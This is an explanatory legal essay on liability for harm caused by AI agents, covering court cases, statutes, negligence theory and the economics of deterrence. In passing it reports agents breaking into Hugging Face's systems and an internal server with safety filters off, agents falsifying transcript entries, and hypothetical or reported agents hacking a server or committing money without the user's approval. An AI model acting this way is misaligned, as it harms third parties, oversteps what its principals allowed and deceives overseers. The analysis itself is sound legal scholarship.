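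US anti-discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let the case continue on that basis. She reasoned that, if Mobley's allegations were true, the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting candidates, and the software was doing more than mechanically applying the employers' own criteria. The "agent" here is Workday, a company with legal capacity and assets, and the software is only its tool.

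A claimant using this route must show that this delegation occurred and that the outcome was unlawful. Mobley's main theory, disparate impact, makes unlawfulness easier to show because the test is whether a practice disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient reason. He does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, which avoids the problem the court faced in *Quoine*.

The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so the judge decided only whether the allegations could support a claim. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go ahead provisionally on behalf of other applicants over 40. The argument depends on the wording of employment statutes and would not obviously help a customer of the shop. Nor does it protect an employer that buys such a product, since the employer can still be sued alongside the vendor.

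### Intent and access in computer-misuse law

The Hugging Face attack would have been a crime if a human had carried it out deliberately. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and it also lets victims sue. If an agent breaks in and nobody at the organisation wanted it to, it is hard to say who intended the access.

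A federal appeals court came close to answering this question in August 2026 but decided a narrower one. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity did not comply. It also chose not to have the browser signal when the assistant was active, although such a signal would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues.

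On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction. As Judge Milan Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information from a protected computer, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year. The court considered only whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. It reasoned that the word "whoever" refers to a person, and the assistant "is a tool, not a person". It is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not by itself amount to access.

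The court held, on the record before it, that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its computers within the meaning of the federal act. It reached the same conclusion under California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, even though that law also covers a person who causes a computer "to be accessed". The court did not decide whether the user had authorisation or what counts as intent. It also left open whether a vendor that exercised more control over its assistant might access a computer through it, and whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Smith wrote that the court was not establishing a new legal regime for AI agents.

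Two considerations seem to have strongly influenced the appeals court. The statute is mainly criminal, so courts resolve real ambiguities in a defendant's favour. And if Perplexity were an intruder, the shoppers who had asked for its help might be accomplices. No federal appeals court had previously ruled on whether agents acting for users can lawfully access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*), so the injunction remains lifted, but the lawsuit has gone back to the district court.

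Perplexity succeeded because somebody else was using the tool. But a company that runs an agent for its own purposes is itself the user, so by the same reasoning the access would be the company's.

Perplexity had argued that its assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs. That argument works well enough when the agent does what the user asked. But if a shop tells its agent to check a supplier's stock and the agent breaks into the supplier's database, the shop has arguably "accessed" the database without intending to. The current statute does not clearly address that case.

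The online post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* recommends that, where liability depends on intent, courts should ask whether the AI had that intent and, if so, treat it as the company's. Whoever runs the model would be responsible, so Google would answer for an open Chinese model running on its own hardware. OpenAI would be treated as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself. This would close the gap, but courts would have to hold trials about the mental states of software, with the model's unreliable written reasoning as the main evidence. A legislature could get a similar result more simply by making liability depend on what the company knew when it launched the agent.

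### Laws against blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026. *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Scarcella and Merken, 2026) lists the law among the questions that this summer's breaches have raised. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 had already set a similar rule for consumer protection, under which a company cannot defend a violation by pointing out that generative AI made the statement or did the act.

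These laws are narrow. The California section creates no new liability, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. A shop could not defend itself by saying that the agent, not the shop, did it, but it could still argue that it took every reasonable precaution and that nobody could have expected the harm. If a statute requires knowledge or intent, the claimant still has to prove that the company had it.

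### The suits against OpenAI

The first prominent attempt to use the new section came on 29 September 2026, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the complaint. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused somebody or something to do so, in breach of the California computer-crime law also at issue in the Amazon case. LASST cites section 1714.46 to block the argument that the agents did the hacking, and says OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer.

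LASST has a stronger case on attribution than Amazon had, because OpenAI launched the agents itself, with no customer in between. The harder part is showing that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI turned off the filters that restrict dangerous cyber activity and then failed to supervise the agents carefully, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. If true, that suggests carelessness, perhaps recklessness. The most useful fact for LASST may be OpenAI's admission that it resumed the tests after agents had taken over an internal server. Even so, OpenAI could have known that agents had escaped once without knowing that they would enter Hugging Face.

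LASST also has to show that it is entitled to sue, and Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST says the incident forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports, and it relies on this to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law. The argument has some legal support, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar diversion of staff time as grounds to sue in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). But section 1714.46 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and OpenAI may well reply that a nonprofit's staff time is only distantly connected to what its agents did. LASST wants a court order that would keep the agents out of other people's systems and change how OpenAI develops its models. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and no court has yet ruled on it.

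Florida's case takes another approach. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed it on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, under the state's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices and under common law. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children who were considering suicide, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The deception claim concerns what OpenAI told the public about its product, so the state can point to statements made by people and does not need a theory about the chatbot's intentions. This approach can be used against any company that promises more than its agent can deliver, but it does not help a victim who received no such promise.

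A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency, which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, is also looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law. In November, nonprofits asked a California court to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies, including OpenAI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). That suit mainly aims to prevent future catastrophes, so it is unlikely to settle much about who is responsible for a particular agent's act.

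### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would address intent. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could go to court to stop operators or developers from committing hacking offences.

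Under the bill, a developer's liability would depend largely on what the company had reason to know about its product, rather than on what anyone intended. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, since it was measuring that ability, so the argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

The standard for operators, a term that would presumably include many deployers, is less clear. MeriTalk's summary describes the agent as acting recklessly, but recklessness normally means that somebody was aware of a risk and ignored it. Read literally, the clause would require courts to decide whether a language model was aware of a risk. Hawley's own account avoids this problem by applying recklessness to a human decision. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as writing that the law would make users liable "when they deploy the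 agents in a reckless way". If the bill advances, its drafters would do well to word the standard that way.

In *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the law firm Dickinson Wright still described the bill as a proposal on 9 November. The bill's prospects are uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new regulation of AI.

Even if it passed, the bill would probably not help the car rental firms. PocketOS's agent used PocketOS's own valid token, and it would be hard to call that hacking. The firms' case would still depend on whether PocketOS, or one of its suppliers, had failed to take reasonable care.

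## Who is at fault when nobody foresaw what the agent would do

To win a negligence claim, the rental firms would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them), that it breached this duty by acting carelessly, and that the carelessness caused their loss. The loss must also not be too remote, meaning that it must be of a type a reasonable person would have foreseen. These elements are much the same across the common-law countries, which include Singapore, England and the United States. Each is harder to prove when an agent does something nobody expected.

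### A break-in to book a class

IMDA's working group applied the elements to a hypothetical case. Alice has a personal assistant agent that operates her browser. She has given it a link to a document, stored by a cloud company, that contains her name, phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it makes a purchase, opens sensitive data or takes any other high-impact action that she has not already authorised.

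One day she tells it to sign up for a popular class. Booking opens at midnight, but the cloud company's service is down for maintenance then, so the agent cannot open the document. It hacks into the company's servers to get the data. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs the company money, and makes other customers' documents public. Criminals use some of the leaked data for identity theft.

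Everyone had taken some precautions. Alice had written her instruction, and the cloud company had industry-standard security. The agent's vendor had banned illegal uses and warned that the agent might act unexpectedly, though its terms also made users responsible for whatever the agent did. Before the break-in, the model wrote that it would normally consult Alice about such a high-impact action, but that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

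### Duty and breach

The working group had little doubt that carelessness by any of the companies could foreseeably harm the cloud company and its customers. Singapore's courts also require proximity, a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the two sides. The vendor had no dealings with the people whose documents leaked, and if it owed them a duty, it would be hard to name anyone online to whom it did not owe one. Some members replied that companies which sell agents at scale know they have to keep patching them, and that whoever controls how an agent runs ought to have the people it could harm in mind, but neither argument sets a limit on the duty.

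Liability also depends on the kind of loss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, a law-review article mainly about American law, notes that people have a general duty to take reasonable care when they create a risk of physical harm, but no general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss. Deploying an AI creates no special duty of care. A hospital therefore owes its patients a duty whether or not it uses an agent, whereas a shop whose agent disrupts a stranger's server may not be liable to the stranger in negligence.

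If the defendant owed a duty, the court considers what a reasonable person in its position would have done with the things it controlled. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could have told its customers how often the model failed to ask for confirmation. The vendor could have tested for the same failings and built an approval feature that worked. The software that moves the mouse and clicks came from another company and worked as intended. Whether that company should have added safeguards might depend on how the hack happened, such as whether the agent went through a website already known to be harmful.

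The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a reasonable non-technical user. She could have watched the agent all night, but that would have defeated the purpose of using it. A court would probably expect more from a company that used the same agent to book staff training. The group also thought a deployer could be careless just by choosing the wrong task for an agent.

American courts often weigh precautions with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

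B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. The £5,000 approval checkpoint discussed earlier, which removed a 2% chance of £1 million in damage, easily passes this test.

The formula also shows why a deployer can be careless about something it never imagined. Suppose an agent could cause that £1 million loss by a hundred different routes, each with a 0.02% chance a year. Preventing any one of them is worth only £200, so it would not be worth spending £5,000 on. But a checkpoint that blocks all hundred removes about a 2% chance of the loss and is worth about £20,000. The deployer was careless to leave the routes open, even if it had never thought of the one the agent took.

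However, the working group accepted that a court might find that everybody in Alice's case had been careful enough. The negligence claims would then fail, and the cloud company and the victims of identity theft would bear their own losses.

### What somebody has to foresee

A negligence claim would probably not fail just because nobody foresaw that a booking assistant would break into a server to fetch a card number. A person can foresee the risk of harm, the type of harm or how the harm comes about, and the last of these generally doesn't have to be foreseen in negligence.

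| What a reasonable person might foresee | Its role in negligence | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Risk: carelessness with the agent could harm somebody in the claimant's position | Necessary for a duty of care | Foreseeable, in the working group's view |
| Type: the harm would be of this kind, such as financial loss or physical injury | Limits the losses a claimant can recover | Arguable either way, depending on how broadly a court describes the loss |
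| Manner: the harm would come about in this way | Generally irrelevant | Not foreseen, but this alone does not defeat the claim |

The classic authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended, with paraffin lamps around it. A boy was playing with one of the lamps when it fell into the hole and caused an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could have predicted that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though hardly anyone would have predicted an explosion.

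The same reasoning covers many agent failures. A shop's refund agent might email a customer's address to a stranger because it confused two conversations, or because it followed instructions hidden in a complaint. The shop may not have foreseen either cause, but the harm in both cases is the disclosure of personal data, an obvious danger when an agent can read customer records and send email.

IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company that deployed it may not have foreseen theft, but it would have foreseen that an agent trading with real money could cause financial loss, if only through bad trades. Treating both as "financial loss" seems a little too easy, because bad trades mostly hurt the company and its clients, while theft hurts strangers. IMDA acknowledges that the type of harm and the manner in which it happens can be hard to distinguish.

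Alice's case has the same problem. If the type of harm is "financial loss", it was foreseeable from an agent with access to a credit card. If it is "loss caused by breaking into another company's servers", the vendor can argue that this was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for an assistant meant for daily errands. There is no formula for how broadly a court should describe a loss, and each side's lawyers will choose the description that suits them.

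### Whether unpredictability is itself foreseeable

Some members of the working group thought the defendants should not be able to use surprise as a defence at all. Everyone in the business knows that agents do unplanned things, so those who develop, deploy or use them have arguably foreseen this and accepted the risk. Somebody has also usually chosen to give the agent its autonomy, and in this case somebody decided to let it use a web browser.

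The objection is that "something unexpected may happen" does not identify a type of harm. If so general an expectation were enough, every harm would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. A defendant who had been careless in some small way would have to pay for any harm that resulted.

That objection is sound, but a deployer usually knows, or can find out, what its agent has access to. An agent that can read customers' addresses can disclose them, whatever leads it to do so. PocketOS's token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, so anyone who had checked what the token allowed could have foreseen that data might be lost. A court would then have to decide whether PocketOS should have checked. In such cases, the agent's permissions are a reasonable guide to the types of harm to expect, even though nobody could have listed its possible plans.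 This helps less with Alice's agent, because nobody knows everything that an agent with an ordinary browser can do.

What is foreseeable also changes as incidents become public. The case IMDA published in May 2026 was invented, but in July OpenAI's agents actually broke into another company's systems while struggling to complete a task. Courts consider what was foreseeable when the defendant was careless, so a vendor that sold a poorly tested assistant in the spring has a better excuse than one that sells the same product now. The later vendor could still argue that the attack involved a research model with its safety filters off, and so is weak evidence of what a booking assistant might do.

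### Proving what went wrong

A claimant who shows that the harm was foreseeable must also prove whose carelessness caused it. Alice's agent acted as it did because of some combination of the model's training, the vendor's design and her own instructions. Some of this is conventional code, which an expert can examine if the owner hands it over, though that takes time and money. The model is harder to examine because its behaviour depends on the quantity and quality of its training data, and there is no agreed number of examples that makes a model "properly trained". Some members of the group concluded that a claimant would find it almost impossible to pinpoint the fault. Others saw an ordinary problem of complicated evidence, of a kind courts have dealt with before.

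Herbosch points out that causation is also hard to prove. Even a well-made agent sometimes makes mistakes, so proof that a developer cut corners does not show that better work would have prevented a particular mistake. Similarly, if a deployer relied on an agent when it should have used a person, the person might have made a mistake too. In American courts, a claimant normally has to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. A claimant who lost £10,000 would therefore get nothing if proper testing would have had only a 30% chance of preventing the loss.

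Courts have softened this rule in some medical cases, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Under "loss of chance", the claimant receives the full loss multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it, which here would be £3,000. Herbosch suggests extending this approach to AI. It would help claimants when that probability is below 50%, but somebody would still have to estimate it.

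The agent's written reasoning is one source of evidence about why it acted, though it may not be a faithful record. If it is accurate, it helps Alice, because it shows that the agent registered her instruction and went ahead anyway, so better wording would probably have made no difference. More reliable methods, such as studying the model's internal workings, would need experts whom few claimants can afford.

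In principle, rerunning the agent many times could provide better evidence. Suppose an expert ran the same agent on the same task 1,000 times without the safeguard that the vendor had left out, then 1,000 times with it. If the agent broke in 40 times without the safeguard and 10 times with it, the safeguard would have prevented about three-quarters of the break-ins. A court could then reasonably conclude that leaving it out had more likely than not caused the break-in at issue. The expert would need the exact version of the model, a full record of its instructions and a realistic copy of the systems it was dealing with. The companies being sued would hold most of these, and might have replaced the model by the time of the trial.

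### Liability without fault

The case for strict liability is strongest when everybody has been careful and somebody has still been hurt. The people whose documents leaked did not choose the agent and gained nothing from it. Herbosch argues that it makes no sense to leave the loss with such victims in the hope that they will be more careful, because they cannot protect themselves. The companies, however, chose to build or use something they knew to be unpredictable.

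Strict liability would also spare victims most of the dispute about who did what. The working group discussed one version in which a defined group of companies, such as the developer, vendor and deployer, would share liability, and a victim could claim against any of them. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves according to how much control each had. Dividing the cost could take years, so another option is to require one company, chosen for its financial strength or its closeness to the harm, to pay the victim first.

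The common law has imposed liability of this sort before. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir on the defendant's land flooded a neighbour's mine, and he had to pay without proof that he had been careless. The rule covers dangerous things that escape from somebody's land. Some members of the group saw a useful parallel between such an escape and an agent's unexpected behaviour, but others did not want to class AI agents as dangerous things.

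One objection is that the companies' liability would have no clear limit. A reservoir can flood only the land below it, while a general-purpose agent can harm people anywhere, and companies that can't estimate what they might owe may stay out of the market. The objection is serious, and it applies most strongly to agents that can browse the web freely. A deployer that has narrowed its agent's permissions has a much better idea of the worst that could happen.

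Strict liability might also make users careless, because somebody else would pay. Courts can reduce this effect by awarding less to claimants who contributed to their own loss, but that doesn't help when a careless user harms a stranger.

The complaint that strict liability treats careful and careless companies alike is even weaker. Careful companies should have fewer accidents to pay for, and when several companies share a liability, a court can make the careless one bear more of the final cost. Some members of the group added that a careful company still released its agent knowing it was unpredictable, so its care should not automatically excuse it from paying.

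The working group considered several compromises, and Alice's case shows how much each would leave out:

- A cap would limit the amount a company has to pay, or limit how far from the agent the harm can be. If liability stopped one step away, the cloud company could recover its losses, but its customers might not.
- Strict liability only for high-risk uses would probably not apply, because nobody would put booking a class on a list of dangerous activities. The danger came from what the agent was able to do, not from the task.
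- A reversed burden of proof would require the companies to show that they had been careful. It would help if the evidence was sitting on the vendor's servers, but a vendor that really had been careful would prove it and win.

### When the agent is a defective product

Most American states already hold manufacturers strictly liable for some defective products, but Herbosch explains why this is of limited help with AI agents. Liability is strict for a manufacturing defect, where a product departs from its intended design, such as a car with a faulty sensor. If an agent causes harm because of how its developer trained it, courts will usually treat this as a design defect. Many courts then require proof that the developer could reasonably have used a safer design, which is close to a negligence test. An adequate warning may also protect the developer, and these rules generally don't cover purely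 economic loss.

Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. The proposal is ingenious, but it would not cover a well-trained model that still does something terrible.

The European Union has changed its law more directly. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024) classes software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The new directive applies to products put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive.

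A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. This nearly adopts the argument that unpredictability is itself foreseeable. However, manufacturers have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence.

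The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely.

But the directive covers a narrow set of losses, and only individuals can claim. They can recover for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. Purely economic loss and breaches of privacy are not enough by themselves. In Alice's case, the cloud company and the car rental firms could not claim because they are businesses, and the data the rental firms lost was business data. The cloud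 company's customers had their data leaked, not destroyed, and the money they lost to identity theft would probably count as purely economic loss. They would all have to rely on other laws.

The directive mainly targets manufacturers, including software developers and companies that supply a defective component, such as an AI model inside an agent. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can pursue an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A shop that only uses an agent it has bought is not liable under the directive, but one that builds its own agent counts as a manufacturer, and one that substantially modifies a bought agent may too. A deployer therefore has reason to check whether its changes have made it a manufacturer.

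### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a machine learns its own behaviour and nobody has enough control over it to deserve blame for what it does. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) make a related argument about today's agents in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*. Because an agent's behaviour is partly random, changes as people interact with it and adapts to new settings, it can be practically impossible to tell which parts of a result came from the human and which from the machine. They call this "unmappability". They also warn of "moral crumple zones", meaning people who take the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Alice would be one if a court enforced the vendor's terms against her.

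One proposal for tort law, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence, would replace the search for causes with strict liability or no-fault schemes at the level of the enterprise or a whole sector. The general principle behind it applies only if the origins of a result remain unclear despite reasonable record-keeping.

Herbosch thinks that much of this literature exaggerates how new AI is. In his view, today's agents are "weak" AI that performs specific tasks, so the category of harm is easy to foresee even if the exact mistake is not. For example, a tool that reads medical scans may misread one, and a self-driving car may hit somebody. A victim does not need to show that anybody could have foreseen the exact mistake.

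This answer works well for scan readers and cars, but much less well for Alice's agent, which can do almost anything a person can do in a browser. Herbosch acknowledges that his argument could weaken as agents become more autonomous. His *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), a shorter version for the website Lawfare, accepts that more fundamental reform may become necessary if AI keeps advancing rapidly, and that courts may have to pay more attention to the agent's own behaviour. General-purpose agents have already become somewhat more autonomous.

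He is also less satisfied with current law than his talk of "refinements" suggests. He wants developers to be strictly liable for most harm, with exceptions such as when a deployer made a free and informed choice to take the risk. Deployers would still be liable only for negligence, but the standard would be stricter the more they knew. For a well-informed deployer of a simple tool, it would be close to strict liability. Where an AI system brings wide benefits that its makers and users cannot charge for, he thinks society should share the cost of accidents, perhaps through compulsory insurance.

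Herbosch, like Mukherjee and Chang, therefore ends up favouring some strict liability. They differ more on whether courts can still trace causes. Unmappability seems a bigger problem for copyright, where the owner of a report may need to show which parts a human wrote. The cloud company needs to know whose agent broke in and which company has to pay, but it doesn't need to separate Alice's contribution from the machine's. In a case like this, the logs could probably show whose agent it was, and a legislature can settle which company pays without deciding who deserves blame.

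### Dividing fault by who planned what

Foreseeing a broad category of harm may establish that several parties had to be careful, but it doesn't show how to divide the fault between them. Yao (2026) makes this criticism in *Acting with AI* and proposes that courts examine how the human and the agent shared the planning. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who understands plans as commitments that guide later decisions and let people coordinate. Yao argues only that agents behave as if they had such commitments, which leads people to trust them as partners and supervise them less.

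If a human controls every step, the agent is a tool, and the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings apply. If the human sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps, or the agent gives advice that the human carries out, Yao would borrow from the rules on independent contractors and professional advice. Yao uses the term "autonomous drift" for cases where the agent changes its intermediate goals or takes new steps without checking with the user. The closest existing rules for these cases are strict product liability and the limits on an employer's responsibility when an employee departs from the job. A single incident can pass through more than one of these stages.

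One of Yao's examples comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him, though he eventually attended for nearly €4,000. He had authorised the agent to contact people, and one could argue that a sponsorship was a way of getting him in. For Yao, the crucial question is whether Heyneman and the agent ever shared a plan that included paying for a sponsorship, or whether the agent chose that route without asking him.

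On this approach, Alice has a strong defence. She set the goal and left the steps to the agent, but she had told it to ask before doing anything high-impact, and it did not ask her about the break-in. Fault would fall mainly on the companies that built the agent. The employee analogy supports this conclusion less clearly, because the agent was still trying to book her class and had no business of its own to pursue.

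Yao's main evidence would be the log of the interaction, which is more practical than trying to interpret a neural network. But relying on the log makes the outcome depend on a record that one of the defendants probably keeps, and METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified entries in their transcripts.

Companies that deploy agents could also exploit the approach. A shop could write "ask before doing anything important" in its agent's instructions, give the agent unrestricted access, and blame the developer when the agent doesn't ask. To prevent this, courts would have to consider what the shop allowed the agent to do as well as what it told the agent to do. If a shop wrote a £100 refund limit into the instructions when it could have set one in the payment tool, it should struggle to argue that a £900 refund was entirely somebody else's fault.

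## Whether liability pays victims and makes organisations careful

Even if the law settled these arguments and made a company pay for whatever its agent does, victims would be paid only if they could find the company and it had the money. The company would take only those precautions that cost less than the claims it expected them to prevent. A simple economic model of this choice shows fairly exactly when liability makes organisations careful.

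### The company's calculation

Let x be what a company spends on precautions in a year, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and H the harm an accident does to other people. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)H

which is the cost of the precautions plus the harm that society can still expect. This is the starting point for Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Each extra dollar of care reduces the risk by a little less than the one before, so the company should keep spending until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm.

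A company under strict liability would choose the same level if it always paid for the whole of H. But there is only some chance, q, that anybody makes it pay, and there is a limit, A, to what it can pay. So it minimises

x + q × p(x) × min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is whichever is smaller, the harm or the company's means. Earlier writers often treated q and A as one problem. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating them, which makes sense for agents. A rich company whose agent leaves no trace has a low q, while a start-up with two employees has a low A, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

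In an invented example, a company runs an agent that has a 2% chance each year of doing $50 million of harm to outsiders. A control costing $320,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $1 million a year to $250,000, so the control would prevent $750,000 of expected harm a year, more than twice what it costs. The table shows how much the company itself would gain.

| Situation | What the control saves the company under strict liability | What running the agent without the control costs it under negligence | Does it buy the control for $320,000? |
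|---|---|---|---|
| It always pays in full | $750,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |
| It pays only half the time (q = 0.5) | $375,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| It can pay only $30 million (A = $30 million) | $450,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| Both | $225,000 | $300,000 | No, under either rule |

With only one of these weaknesses, the company would still have enough reason to buy the control. But their effects multiply, so both together reduce its gain under strict liability to 0.5 × 1.5% × $30 million, or $225,000.

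The figures for negligence are higher because a company that has taken reasonable care owes nothing, even for the accidents that still happen. The control therefore saves it all of its expected liability, not just three-quarters. That saving is 0.5 × 2% × $30 million, or $300,000, so being careless is still $20,000 a year cheaper. If the control cost $280,000, the company would buy it under negligence but not under strict liability.

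That advantage depends on courts knowing that the control exists and treating leaving it out as careless. A claimant also has to prove that the missing control caused the accident, which is feasible here because the control would have prevented three in four accidents. If it prevented fewer than half, the claim could fail for lack of that proof, leaving strict liability as the stronger incentive.

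### Companies that cannot pay

Shavell calls a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay everything it owes. Someone with $30,000 loses no more from a $100,000 liability than from a $30,000 one, so the extra $70,000 has no effect on their behaviour. They will take too little care, and they may also take up activities they should have avoided. In Shavell's example, a utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

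Shavell shows that under strict liability, a company with few enough assets takes no care, and beyond that point care increases with wealth. Under negligence, a company is careless below a certain level of assets and takes all the care the law requires above it. If victims always claim, a company needs more than about $21 million in assets before it has a financial reason to buy the invented control under strict liability, but only $16 million under negligence. If only half the accidents lead to a payment, both thresholds double.

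A refund agent will never cause more harm than a large retailer can pay for. The problem is more serious when a small firm's agent has wide access to other people's systems, or when a rich group runs its agents through a subsidiary with hardly any money. Shavell notes that courts can sometimes make the parent company pay for harm caused by its subsidiary.

Even the richest developers could not pay for a large enough catastrophe. Partly for that reason, Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law-review article, that negligence is a better basis than strict liability for governing the companies that train the most capable models. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk of that harm from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million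 and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the better programmes, but his own figures seem to support this only for the advanced one. The basic programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance that the developer loses its $5 billion, so its expected cost is $60 million. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer will pay $50 million for it and escape liability. The comprehensive programme is easily the best for society, but it costs $200 million. If courts insist on it, the developer will choose the basic programme because its expected cost is lower. Courts would therefore get more care by requiring the advanced programme than by requiring the comprehensive one.

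He also makes a less mathematical argument, which may matter more inside a company. Under negligence, the company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practice will give them some protection if something goes badly wrong. Under strict liability they can't say that, so the decision is more likely to rest with people who worry less about risk.

### Harm that nobody traces or sues over

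In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a public registry of code, to suspend new sign-ups. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers later connected the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, partly because some of the package names contained the letters "oai". OpenAI has said it is investigating. If the researchers are right, RubyGems had to rely on outsiders to learn whom it could hold responsible. An agent that left fewer clues might never have been traced to its owner.

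Victims who know whom to blame may still not sue. The Indian Express reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI, although he told CBS he feared attacks by agents whose creators are not accountable for them. He may have good reasons not to sue, since lawsuits are slow and expensive and companies in the same industry usually have other business with each other. Victims of small losses have even less reason to sue, because a £5 refund error is not worth a lawyer's fee.

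Even if one victim is unwilling to sue, q stays above zero because others might. The Indian Express lists possible claimants after a break-in, including customers whose data leaked, employees, shareholders and government agencies. LASST has already sued, although it was not hacked. But none of these claimants would recover Hugging Face's costs.

In principle, a court could correct for the missing claims by raising damages. If only half of all accidents lead to a payment, doubling the damages would restore the company's incentive to be careful. But someone would have to estimate how many accidents lead to no payment, and raising damages from $50 million to $100 million would not make a company pay more if it already cannot pay $50 million.

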